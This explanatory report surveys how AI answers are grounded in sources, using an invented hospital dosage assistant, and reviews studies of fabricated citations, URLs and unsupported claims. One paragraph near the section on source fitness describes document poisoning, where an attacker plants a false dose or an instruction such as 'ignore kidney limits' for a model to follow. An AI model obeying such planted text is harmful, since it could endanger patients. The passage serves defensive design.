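A cut-off that worked on past questions may have done so by chance. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that allow for this when setting the cut-off and give a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, though the assistant will then have to refer more questions.

Suppose the hospital wants at most a 2% chance that the assistant answers the next question and gets it wrong. Pharmacists mark its answers to n past questions. The hospital then lowers the cut-off as far as it can while keeping

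(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.02

where k is the number of wrong answers above the cut-off. The added 1 in the numerator treats the next question as if it might be an error. With 499 marked questions, k can be at most 9, so the hospital stops just before the cut-off would release a tenth wrong answer.

The 2% applies to all questions, including those the assistant refers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* stresses that this differs from the error rate among the answers people see. A nurse reading an answer cares about the second rate, which can be higher. If the assistant answers only a fifth of the questions, up to 10% of its answers could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

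The guarantee also requires exchangeability, meaning that the next question could just as easily have been one of the marked ones. A revised drug list, a new ward or a model update can break this condition. The nurses can also break it if they learn which questions the assistant handles well and start bringing it harder ones. The hospital would then have to mark new questions and set the cut-off again. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* tested a related problem by fitting a correction to the model's confidence on one set of trivia questions and applying it unchanged to another. According to the study, that approach offers no comparable guarantee after the data change.

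Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies only to the average across all kinds of question. Recently changed doses make up 0.5% of what nurses ask, so the assistant could get every one of them wrong and still meet the 2% limit. The hospital can protect against this by setting a separate cut-off for changed doses, but the formula then requires at least 49 marked questions about changed doses for a 2% limit, or 999 for a 0.1% limit. With only 49, the cut-off for the 2% limit must exclude every wrong answer among them.

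## How are AI answers tied to verified sources?

A hospital can use confidence scores to decide which answers to doubt, but its pharmacists still need a source to check those answers against, which grounding provides. Most organisations ground answers in a set of documents, usually through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They wanted a model whose knowledge people could inspect and revise. They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and trained a system to find the passages most relevant to a question and write an answer from them. On a standard set of questions, the system answered 44.5% exactly right, compared with at most 36.6% for much larger models that answered from memory. They could also update its knowledge by replacing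 the passages, without retraining.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a nurse asks the dosage assistant, "How much corvamycin for an adult with an eGFR of 25?" Corvamycin is an invented antibiotic. The eGFR measures how well the kidneys filter blood, and a low number means they filter poorly. The hospital's drug list has this entry:

> Corvamycin. Adults: 500 mg every 8 hours. If eGFR is below 30: 500 mg every 12 hours.

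The right answer is therefore 500 mg every 12 hours.

Before anyone asks a question, the hospital chooses which documents the assistant may use and records a version and date for each. Suppose last year's list gave every adult 500 mg every 8 hours. If that list is still in the collection, the nurse may get the wrong interval even if every later step works perfectly.

Software then splits the documents into short passages. A simple rule, such as cutting every 100 words, can separate the sentence about kidney function from the drug's name, leaving a passage that gives a dose without naming the drug. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes several remedies, including letting a language model choose where to cut. For a drug list, keeping each entry whole is simpler.

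Next, the system builds an index. For keyword search, the index records which words occur in each passage. For search by meaning, a neural network turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. If nobody rebuilds the index after the hospital revises its drug list, the assistant will keep finding the old text.

When the nurse's question arrives, the system turns it into an embedding and compares it with each passage's embedding by multiplying the numbers in the same positions and adding the results. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question is (0.9, 0.1), a passage about doses at (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, and a passage about storage at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18.

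Searching by meaning can match "weak kidneys" with "renal impairment", though the phrases share no words. It can also return the entry for the wrong antibiotic, because entries for two antibiotics mean almost the same thing. A word search misses paraphrases, but Tang and colleagues consider it often safer for rare terms such as proper names, which would include drug names. Many systems run both searches and merge the rankings. A common formula gives a passage 1/(60 + rank) points from each search. A passage ranked third by words and first by meaning gets 1/63 + 1/61 = 0.0323, slightly more than the 0.0320 for one ranked first by words and fourth by meaning.

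Some systems rewrite the question before they search. In one method, the model drafts a hypothetical answer, and the system looks for passages that resemble it. Tang and colleagues warn that the search will match this generated text even if the documents don't support it. For example, if the draft guessed "every 8 hours", the search could return last year's list.

A slower model then reranks the results by reading each passage together with the question. If the system keeps five passages and the reranker puts the right one sixth, the assistant answers without it.

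The system places the surviving passages in the model's input along with the question. Irrelevant passages can distract the model. Tang and colleagues also warn that models overlook facts in the middle of a long input, though Queen and Zou's retests suggest that current models mostly no longer have this weakness.

The model can still give a wrong answer when the search finds the right passage. For example, it might use the first interval in the entry, every 8 hours, and miss the exception. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that models sometimes answered wrongly even when the passages contained everything they needed, so a hospital cannot fix every error by improving the search.

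Finally, the assistant cites a passage, and it may cite the wrong one.

### Agents that search repeatedly

A single search suits the corvamycin question, but "Which of this patient's five medicines need a lower dose now that his eGFR is 25?" takes at least five lookups. *Agentic-R* (2026) describes how an agent splits such a question into smaller ones, searches for each, and uses what it finds to decide what to look for next. *ITER* (2026) traces the approach to systems such as WebGPT and ReAct, which made searching an action that a model could take while working on a problem.

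Tang and colleagues define agentic RAG as a system in which the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. A program that always searches three times is not agentic, because its designer fixed the steps in advance.

Each of those decisions can be wrong. An agent may skip the search because it seems to have the answer already, and Tang and colleagues note that models are poor at assessing their own knowledge. It may also stop searching too early or too late. In one system that Tang and colleagues discuss, a question took 0.35 seconds without a search, 3.08 seconds with one search and 27.18 seconds with repeated searches. Repeated searching also made the answers worse on questions that needed only one search.

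A hospital could therefore require at least one search for every dosing question and reserve the agent for questions with several parts. Even a good agent can only find what is in the collection, so it would not correct an outdated drug list.

### Three ways to attach a citation

The model can cite sources as it writes the answer, it can quote source passages exactly, or a separate step can find sources after the answer is finished.

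Saxena and Gaur (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing sources while an answer is being written with adding citations afterwards. Adding them afterwards left fewer statements without a source, but citing during writing was more precise. Saxena and Gaur recommend starting with citations added afterwards in high-stakes settings, and citing during writing for jobs such as strict claim verification.

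That advice makes sense if the main worry is a statement with no source. But software that adds citations afterwards often looks for the most similar passage, which *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) points out is not necessarily the best evidence. For example, "Corvamycin: 500 mg every 8 hours" is almost identical to "Corvamycin: 500 mg every 12 hours" but contradicts it.

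Exact quotations have the advantage that an ordinary program can check them. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) describes a real court filing that cited an actual case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, but attributed to it a sentence about lawyers' duties that does not appear in the opinion. A quick text search would have caught the error.

Models differ in how reliably they supply quotations. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested nine models that were told to back up clinical claims with word-for-word quotes. By its most lenient count, Claude Opus 5 did so for 98.3% of its claims and GPT-4.1 mini for 63.2%.

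The matching program also needs care because quotations from statutes often join the opening words of a provision to one of its later subparagraphs, and a plain text search would reject these as fabricated. *GRACE* (2026), which builds a set of questions on Canadian law, therefore grades its matches. Identical strings get the top grade, followed by matches that differ in spacing or punctuation, and then by separate fragments that all occur in the act. It discards questions whose citations meet none of these grades. A hospital should be stricter about joined fragments. "Corvamycin. Adults: 500 mg … every 12 hours" uses only words from the entry, but it drops the condition about kidney function, so a patient with healthy kidneys could get two doses a day instead of three.

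A quotation that fails to match the stored text may still be genuine. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) checked 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals and found 90.12% of them word for word in the stored text. Some of the rest were genuine but came from a different field of the database, or contained quotation marks that the database stored in another form. According to the study, a match does not show whether the quotation supports the extracted value or whether that value is correct.

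*ACL-Verbatim* (2026) takes quotation furthest by instructing the model to return only passages copied from the documents, or an empty list if nothing fits. An assistant built this way would show the nurse the whole corvamycin entry to read herself. It could not misstate the dose, but it could still show the wrong entry.

### Citations for answers the model already knew

A cited passage may fully support an answer that the model did not take from it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of "What is the capital of Germany?" in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A model can write "Berlin" from its training text and then look for a passage that agrees. The citation is correct because the passage supports the statement, but it is not faithful because the passage had no influence on the answer. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. Citations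 that a separate step adds after the answer is written are always unfaithful in this sense.

Signs of this were present from the start. Lewis and colleagues' system still got 11.8% of questions right when the passages it found did not contain the answer. It also seemed to need its documents only for the first word or so of a book title such as *The Sun Also Rises*, and to complete the rest from memory.

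Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show that a model's citation can change even when its answer doesn't. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, five passages and asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered "Heath Ledger" and cited the article about him. They then copied four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

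About one citation in seven moved in this way on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, compared with one in 11 on a third set and about one in 34 on a set based on web pages. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding right answers did no better, which is unsurprising because the reward did not depend on the citation. The experiment shows that the model chose its citations partly by matching words, but not that the original answer came from memory. Larger models may behave differently.

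Even when a citation is correct, it matters to the hospital whether the model took its answer from the cited source or from memory. A model that answers from memory will go on giving the old dose after the pharmacists revise the dose list. The difference doesn't matter to a nurse who reads the list's corvamycin entry and sees that it agrees with the answer.

The hospital can test whether the assistant is using the list. Tang and colleagues describe a method in which testers remove the evidence or replace it with contradictory evidence, then see whether the answer changes. Pharmacists could make a test copy of the list that gives corvamycin as 400 mg. If the assistant still answers 500 mg, it isn't using the list.

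### Checking an answer claim by claim

An AI answer often mixes supported and unsupported statements, so a single verdict on the whole answer is of little use. Claim checking splits the answer into individual claims, finds evidence for each, and tests whether the evidence entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the evidence must also accept the claim.

Suppose the assistant answers, "For an adult with an eGFR of 25, give 500 mg of corvamycin every 12 hours. The patient should take it with food."

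| Claim | Evidence in the drug list | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The dose of corvamycin for an adult with an eGFR of 25 is 500 mg | "If eGFR is below 30: 500 mg every 12 hours" | Supported |
| The interval for the same patient is 12 hours | The same sentence | Supported |
| Patients should take corvamycin with food | None | Not enough information |

The first two claims need only the small inference that 25 is below 30. The third may be true, but the list does not mention food, so the assistant should delete the sentence or find another source for it. If the answer had given an interval of 8 hours, the verdict on the second claim would have been "contradicted", which is more serious.

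Each claim has to make sense alone, so "it" in the second sentence has to become "corvamycin". The interval also has to keep its condition about kidney function, because "The interval is 12 hours" would be false for most patients.

Splitting a sentence into separate claims also settles cases that are hard to grade whole. *Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a sentence stating that four treatments reduce the symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, when its source covers only two of them. The paper's checker rated this as partial agreement, but the answer key listed it as neutral. If each treatment is graded as a separate claim, the source supports two of the four.

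People also find these judgments hard. Jin and colleagues asked three annotators with biomedical training to rate 100 pairs of claims and article abstracts on a five-point scale, from strong contradiction to strong agreement. The annotators then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a rating for each pair. Their first ratings matched the agreed ones for only 54, 57 and 69 of the 100 pairs.

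Automated checkers can work at a much larger scale. Tang and colleagues describe FIRE, which searches again when there is too little evidence for a verdict, and RARR, which edits unsupported claims out of a text. But Verma found that language models used as checkers often accept a legal citation because the page is on the right topic, even when it doesn't support the point.

Claim checking also cannot detect what an answer leaves out. The answer "Corvamycin for adults is 500 mg every 8 hours" passes every test above because the list contains those words, but it is wrong for this patient. The hospital needs a separate check that the answer addresses the question and includes any warning that applies.

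### Databases, calculators and rules

A drug list can be stored as a database table, where each row would contain a drug, an eGFR range, a dose and an interval. The model would translate the nurse's question into a query for the row where the drug is corvamycin and the range includes 25, and the database would return exactly that row. This method doesn't require splitting text or comparing embeddings. The main risk is then that the model writes the wrong query. If it leaves out the eGFR, the database will return both corvamycin rows, and the assistant may pick the wrong one.

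Tang and colleagues mention PyRAG, which writes a small program for each part of a question, and SLIDERS, which organises long documents into a database before answering. SLIDERS could help an organisation whose rules exist only as text, though it can introduce errors while building the database.

Calculators remove arithmetic errors. If a drug's dose is 15 mg per kilogram and the patient weighs 62 kg, a calculator will return 930 mg. But the model still has to choose the formula and the inputs. If it mistook the weight for 62 pounds, the calculator would return 422 mg, less than half the right dose.

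A rule engine is a program that applies if-then rules written by experts. One rule might be, "If the drug is corvamycin and the eGFR is below 30, reject any interval shorter than 12 hours." The engine always gives the same result for the same input, and a pharmacist can read the rule. It covers only situations the experts anticipated, so the hospital should also decide what happens when the eGFR is missing. Rejecting the answer is safer than skipping the rule.

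In each case the model translates the question, and a conventional program produces the result. The hospital should show or log the query, the inputs and the rule, because most of the remaining errors will be in them.

### The strongest form of grounding

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude runs to about 17 million lines, more than any person could read in a reasonable time. Mathematicians still certified it as correct the day after its release because it is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

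*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean's users have built Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that new proofs can use.

A computer check of a proof does not show that the theorem was stated correctly. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A version stated for all of Lean's natural numbers is false, because they include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any proof of it. A true statement that is weaker than the intended theorem is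 more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, around 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of those does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that it did.

The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how the community checked Alpöge's proof against four criteria:

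- The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people reported that it did.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them and found an exact match.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of these come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, assuming standard set theory.

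The checkers ran on an exported copy of the proof, so any malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them. Rubinstein (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026) separately compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

None of this required anyone to trust Claude or even understand the proof. Rubinstein has drafted a readable guide to it with help from AI models. The proof was already certain, but the 22 November version of the guide, which is 265 pages long, still relies on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove.

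The hospital cannot get this kind of certainty about corvamycin. It could write down a formal question, such as "Which row of the list matches this drug and this eGFR?", and a program could prove that the answer follows from the list. But mathematicians can settle their axioms by agreement, while a drug list can be wrong even if everyone agrees on it. Whether 500 mg every 12 hours is safe for the man in bed 4 depends on clinical trials, on his blood test and on whether the result is really his.

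Most questions in law, medicine and customer service also contain words such as "safe", "reasonable" or "suitable" that have no formal definition, and people would argue about any proposed definition. An organisation can still use a program for the parts that have exact rules, such as maximum doses and filing deadlines.

### What makes a source fit to answer from

Outside mathematics, a grounded answer is only as reliable as its source, so the documents need to be verified as well as the answer. The hospital should know where each document came from, who approved it and whether anyone has changed it since. Without that information, nobody can tell whether a copy of the drug list in someone's email is accurate.

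The source also needs the authority to settle the question. The hospital's own list outranks a textbook on what its nurses should give, and a statute outranks a law firm's summary of it. Authoritative sources can still be wrong. Jin and colleagues used their checker to look for clinical guidelines that cite studies that do not support them. Of the 100 flagged cases they reviewed, a significant proportion were real errors, many about the effects of treatments.

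A publication date alone doesn't show whether a document is still current, so each document should also carry the date it took effect and, once a new version replaces it, the date it expired. The system can then exclude expired documents before it searches, which is safer than leaving them in the collection and relying on the model to account for their dates.

Even current documents may conflict. Suppose the kidney ward's protocol gives corvamycin every 24 hours, but the hospital's general list gives a different interval. Without instructions, a model might choose either interval or combine the two documents. The hospital should decide beforehand which document takes precedence. For example, specialist protocols could override the general list on their own wards. If no rule settles a conflict, the assistant should show both passages and refer the nurse to a pharmacist.

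Anyone who can add text to the documents can influence the answers. An attacker might plant a false dose, or an instruction such as "ignore kidney limits" that the model follows. Khan and Bhuyan's experiment suggests that very little text may be enough to attract a citation. The risk is small for a list that only two pharmacists can edit, and much larger for an assistant that reads web pages, emails or uploaded files. Designers can tell the model to treat passages as evidence and never as instructions, but all four models in the August 2026 study of mathematics problems broke down when instructions conflicted. Restricting who can edit the documents and checking doses with a rule engine are better protection, because neither relies on the model following instructions.

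### When the documents do not contain the answer

The assistant also needs a rule for questions that its documents cannot answer. Joren and colleagues offer a useful test, which is whether the context is sufficient, meaning that the passages contain enough information for some plausible, definite answer to the question. For example, if someone asks which country Ali lives in, the passage "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. The passage becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend.

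A system can test whether a passage is sufficient to answer a question before it replies, because the test doesn't require knowing the right answer. For the corvamycin question, a passage that gives only the standard adult dose would be relevant but insufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, judged sufficiency correctly 93% of the time on 115 difficult examples that people had labelled.

Without such a rule, the stronger models in the study often gave a wrong answer instead of declining when the context was insufficient. But they were also right 35% to 62% of the time in those cases, so a system that always declined would withhold many correct answers. Joren and colleagues therefore use both sufficiency and the model's confidence to decide when to answer. Among the answers given, this raised the share that were correct by 2% to 10%. That is a good compromise for trivia, but a nurse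 cannot verify a dose that does not come from the list, even if it is correct, so the assistant should refer the question.

Good sources are still necessary, because the definition of sufficiency deliberately allows for passages that contain a wrong answer. Last year's drug list, for example, would pass the test. But contradictory passages may count as insufficient, so the test might catch conflicts that the order of precedence has missed.

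### How the errors multiply

A grounded answer depends on several steps in a row. Suppose the search finds the right entry for 95% of questions, the model uses the entry faithfully 97% of the time, and 99% of entries are correct. If these failures are independent, the chance that all three steps succeed is

0.95 × 0.97 × 0.99 = 0.912

or about 91%. Around 9 questions in 100 go wrong somewhere, although no step fails on more than 5.

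Whether the three kinds of failure are independent makes little difference to the total here. If they never fell on the same question, the success rate would be 100 − 5 − 3 − 1 = 91%. If they overlapped as much as possible, it would be 95%. The calculation leaves out cases in which the search fails but the model gives the right dose anyway.

The search is the weakest step and has the most room for improvement. Raising its success rate from 95% to 99% would bring the total to 95.1%, while a perfect drug list would bring it only to 92.2%. If an agent needs three successful searches for one answer and doesn't notice and retry failed ones, all three succeed 0.95³ = 85.7% of the time, and the total falls to 82.3%.

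The assistant can avoid some of these errors by referring a question to a pharmacist when its search doesn't find the answer. Suppose a sufficiency check, which tests whether the retrieved text is enough to answer the question, catches four of the five failed searches in every 100 questions and never flags a successful one. The assistant then answers 96 questions, about 91 of them correctly, so about 95% of the answers nurses see are correct. A pharmacist handles the other four questions.

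## How often do answers with sources still get the sources wrong?

The failure rates in the corvamycin example are invented. Researchers testing real systems have found rates from under 1% to well over half. Much of that variation comes from differences in what they counted as an error and how obscure their questions were.

### Five kinds of citation error

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts the faulty citations in American court filings into five kinds. The table lists them roughly from easiest to hardest for a reader to notice. The legal examples come from the paper, and the last column shows how the dosage assistant could make the same mistake.

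| Kind of error | Legal example | Dosage assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183", from a series of law reports that nobody publishes | An "Antibiotic Policy 14" that the hospital never wrote |
| The details do not match | The name *Boone v. Vinson* with the volume and page number of *Cinel v. Connick* | Corvamycin's name with another drug's entry number |
| The page is wrong | Page 511 of a decision, when the support is on page 514 | The right list, but the page for a different antibiotic |
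| The quotation is altered | "resides within those exclusions", where the original has "falls within those carve-outs" | "500 mg twice daily" in quotation marks, where the list has "500 mg every 12 hours" |
| The source does not support the claim | A real decision cited for a point about defamation that it does not address | The corvamycin entry cited for advice to take the drug with food |

A checker can detect a nonexistent source by searching a catalogue, and a mismatched name by comparing it with the reference. The checker has to open the source to find a wrong page or an altered quotation. An unsupported claim is harder still to detect, because the checker must also understand the passage and the citation itself looks correct. Air Canada's chatbot made this kind of error when it linked to a real page that contradicted its answer.

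Errors that are hard to notice are not always harmful. A nurse who reads "twice daily" will give corvamycin correctly even though the quotation is false, and one who looks for Antibiotic Policy 14 will lose a few minutes. But if the assistant gives the wrong interval and cites the real corvamycin entry, a nurse who sees the citation and doesn't open it may give the wrong dose.

### Invented court cases

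Liu and colleagues asked eight versions of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, to draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts. Each version had been the default in the free product at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The drafts contained more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in CourtListener, a free archive of court decisions, and Westlaw, a subscription database. They counted a citation as fabricated if the case did not exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases.

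The GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25% of their citations. The best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, fabricated 1.23%. The rate then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, and the difference from GPT-4o is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

It is unclear why the fabrication rate rose with GPT-5.1. The obscurity of the cited cases cannot explain the rise on its own. A model might make more mistakes when it cites more obscure cases, because they appear less often in training text, but GPT-4o cited the least-known cases and had the lowest fabrication rate. The cases it cited had a median of as few as 105 citations each, compared with over 500 for GPT-3.5, which mostly cited landmark cases.

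Newer models also put more citations in each document, so each document has more chances to contain an error. If errors are independent, a draft with ten citations has a 12% chance of containing at least one fabrication at GPT-4o's rate and a 49% chance at GPT-5.1's. A lawyer who checks only whether the first few citations exist could easily miss a fabricated one.

The researchers reconstructed their prompts from real filings in which AI had fabricated citations. These prompts may be harder than ordinary legal requests, so a typical user might see a lower rate. But the 6.57% figure leaves out wrong pages, altered quotations and unsupported claims, so the share of citations with any kind of error is higher.

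### Invented web addresses

Assistants that search the web usually cite pages by their addresses, and a program can test whether an address works. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the addresses that ten systems cited when answering research questions in English and Chinese. Two of the systems were deep-research agents, which search many times and write a long report. The study's counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269 addresses, but its abstract gives 53,090.

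When a link failed to load, Rao and colleagues looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed the link as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it did not. The table shows five of the ten systems.

| System | Addresses | Failed to load | Apparently fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
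| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Rao and colleagues report that deep-research agents fabricated 10.7% of the web addresses they gave, while the eight ordinary search systems fabricated 4.8%. This comparison is misleading because Gemini's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the deep-research agents' addresses. OpenAI's agent had a lower fabrication rate than six of the eight search systems. Buyers should therefore compare individual products rather than assume that every deep-research agent is worse.

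The length of the reports matters too. Gemini's agent cited an average of 113 web addresses per question, about 15 of them apparently fabricated. OpenAI's agent cited an average of 41, with one or two apparently fabricated.

The way to fix dead links depends on why they fail. About two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's agent had once led to real pages, so a fresher search index would help. None of the dead links from GPT-4o search preview had a copy in the archive. Rao and colleagues suggest that such addresses did not come from the search results, in which case a fresher index would make no difference.

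Rao and colleagues call their fabrication rates lower bounds, but their method can also overcount fabrications. A real page that has since disappeared would count as fabricated if the archive never saved it. Ovcharov's small database of court decisions made genuine legal citations look invented for the same reason.

Broken web addresses are also the easiest kind of error to fix. Rao and colleagues wrote a short program that tests each address, and let three models use it to correct their own answers to 435 questions. The share of addresses confirmed as broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Paywalls and sites that block automated visitors left between a tenth and a fifth of addresses unclassified, though most of those sampled were live.

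A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the same check but kept proposing addresses it had already flagged. An organisation would do better to have the program delete bad links itself. But the program tests only whether a page loads, and a page that loads may still contain nothing about the claim.

### Medical answers

Jin and colleagues gave 40 medical questions to GPT-4o and GPT-5 and asked for citations in seven formats. To check whether each cited article existed, they tried to match it to an article in PubMed, the main index of medical research. They then used Med-V1, their own small checking model, to judge whether the article supported the claim.

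Jin and colleagues matched 61% to 83% of citations to an article in three formats common in medical journals, but only 45% to 50% in the APA and MLA formats, which are more common in other fields. Across these five formats, the articles they found failed to support the claim 43% to 56% of the time. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o on this measure, although it made several times as many claims.

The other two formats asked for an identifying number alone. Every PubMed number the models gave matched an article, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because PubMed numbers run in sequence, so almost any plausible number belongs to some article. The article failed to support the claim 96% of the time for GPT-4o and 86% for GPT-5. In one case, GPT-5 supported a claim about skin moisturisers with the number of an article about imaging in keyhole surgery. A hospital that checked only whether its assistant's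 reference numbers were valid would have accepted nearly all of these citations.

Answers with more citations also did not have much more support. In the format where GPT-5 wrote the most, its answers averaged 36.3 claims, and a traceable source supported 8.3 of them. Human experts averaged 10.3 claims on the same questions.

The rates of unsupported claims are probably overestimates. Med-V1 checked claims against only titles and abstracts, so it would reject a claim that only the full article supports. It also matched human judgments on just 75% of citations in the collection that the 40 questions came from. The gap between formats is more trustworthy than any single rate, because Med-V1 checked all the formats.

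Doctors also cite sources wrongly. In Jin and colleagues' check of clinical guidelines, Med-V1 flagged about 2,700 of some 57,000 citations as contradicted by their source, and reviewers confirmed 32 of the 100 they examined. If that share holds for the rest, about 1.5% of the cited sources contradict the guideline's claim. This rate is not directly comparable with the models' rates, which also count sources that don't address the claim, but it shows that zero errors is not the right standard for an assistant.

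Web search does not remove the problem in medicine. Rao and colleagues also tested newer models on questions from 32 fields. On healthcare questions, 17.4% of the URLs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited failed to load, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures include pages that once existed.

### What web search fixes

The clearest evidence on search comes from *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that ran the same models with and without it. The benchmark has 950 difficult questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each question began a conversation in which another model, playing the user, asked two follow-up questions. The tested model was instructed to cite a source for every factual claim.

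An automated judge then checked the answers on law, research and medicine claim by claim, reading the cited sources in full where it could. A claim failed if its source did not exist or did not support it. For example, one model claimed that questions in the SimpleQA benchmark cover time-sensitive knowledge. It cited a real paper about the benchmark, but that paper stresses that the answers should not change over time.

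Programming answers seldom cite sources, so the judge checked them for invented software packages, imports and functions, and failed the whole answer if it found one. The table shows the failure rates of the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both ways.

| | Law | Research papers | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
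| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |

Web search helped a great deal with research papers and medicine. In law it helped Opus 4.5 somewhat and GPT-5.2 not at all. In programming it halved GPT-5.2's failures, but Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with it. Organisations cannot assume that web search will make a model more reliable in their field.

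Fan and colleagues also counted the two kinds of failure separately for the research questions. Search cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. The share of claims that the source did not support fell much less for GPT-5.2 (from 73.8% to 51.6%) than for Opus 4.5 (from 83.9% to 29.5%).

Subtracting the bad references from all failures leaves the claims that cite a real source which does not back them.

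| Research questions | All failures | Bad reference | Real source, no support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 52.6% | 6.4% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 29.6% | 7.0% | 22.6% |

Search removed most of GPT-5.2's invented references but barely changed how often it misused real sources. Misused sources, the hardest kind of failure to notice, made up nearly nine in ten of its remaining failures. For Opus 4.5, search halved the misused sources, but they still made up about three-quarters of the remaining failures.

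Fan and colleagues' partial explanation is that many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found. A model can then confirm that a paper exists but has to guess at its details. Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedia-style pages, which it could presumably read, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. The dosage assistant has an advantage because the hospital can give it the full text of every entry.

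In law, research and medicine, failure rates also tended to rise with each turn of a conversation, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again later. The model generates each reply from the whole conversation, including its own mistakes. A nurse who starts a new conversation for each patient would avoid some of these carried-over errors.

These rates do not describe everyday use, because Fan and colleagues chose questions that call for specialised knowledge, and half of their research questions came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims from the research questions, it agreed with two human annotators on 97.0% of decisions about whether a reference was right but only 87.9% of decisions about support, on which the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Such errors could explain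 the difference between 33.5% and 35.6% in law, but the difference between 84% and 30% is far too large.

### Legal research tools

A general web search may be the wrong tool for law, since many decisions are in paid databases. Companies that own such databases sell AI assistants that search them. In 2024 Varun Magesh and colleagues tested several of these assistants, including products from Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) reports that the assistants produced hallucinated content more than 17% of the time.

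That result is mainly of historical interest, because suppliers have had two years to improve their products, but it did show that a curated professional collection was not enough to prevent false statements. Most of the legal questions in HalluHard come from Magesh and colleagues' study, but the two studies' results are not comparable because Fan and colleagues scored individual claims and required a supporting citation for each.

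A law firm could test the current version of a product before buying it by asking the same kinds of questions that Magesh and colleagues used, especially those about recent changes in the law.

### Can the newest models be both better and unreliable?

In Stanford's September 2026 retests of well-known weaknesses, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely made up references. This seems to conflict with GPT-5.1's 6.57% and the failure rates in HalluHard, but there are several ways these results could all be true.

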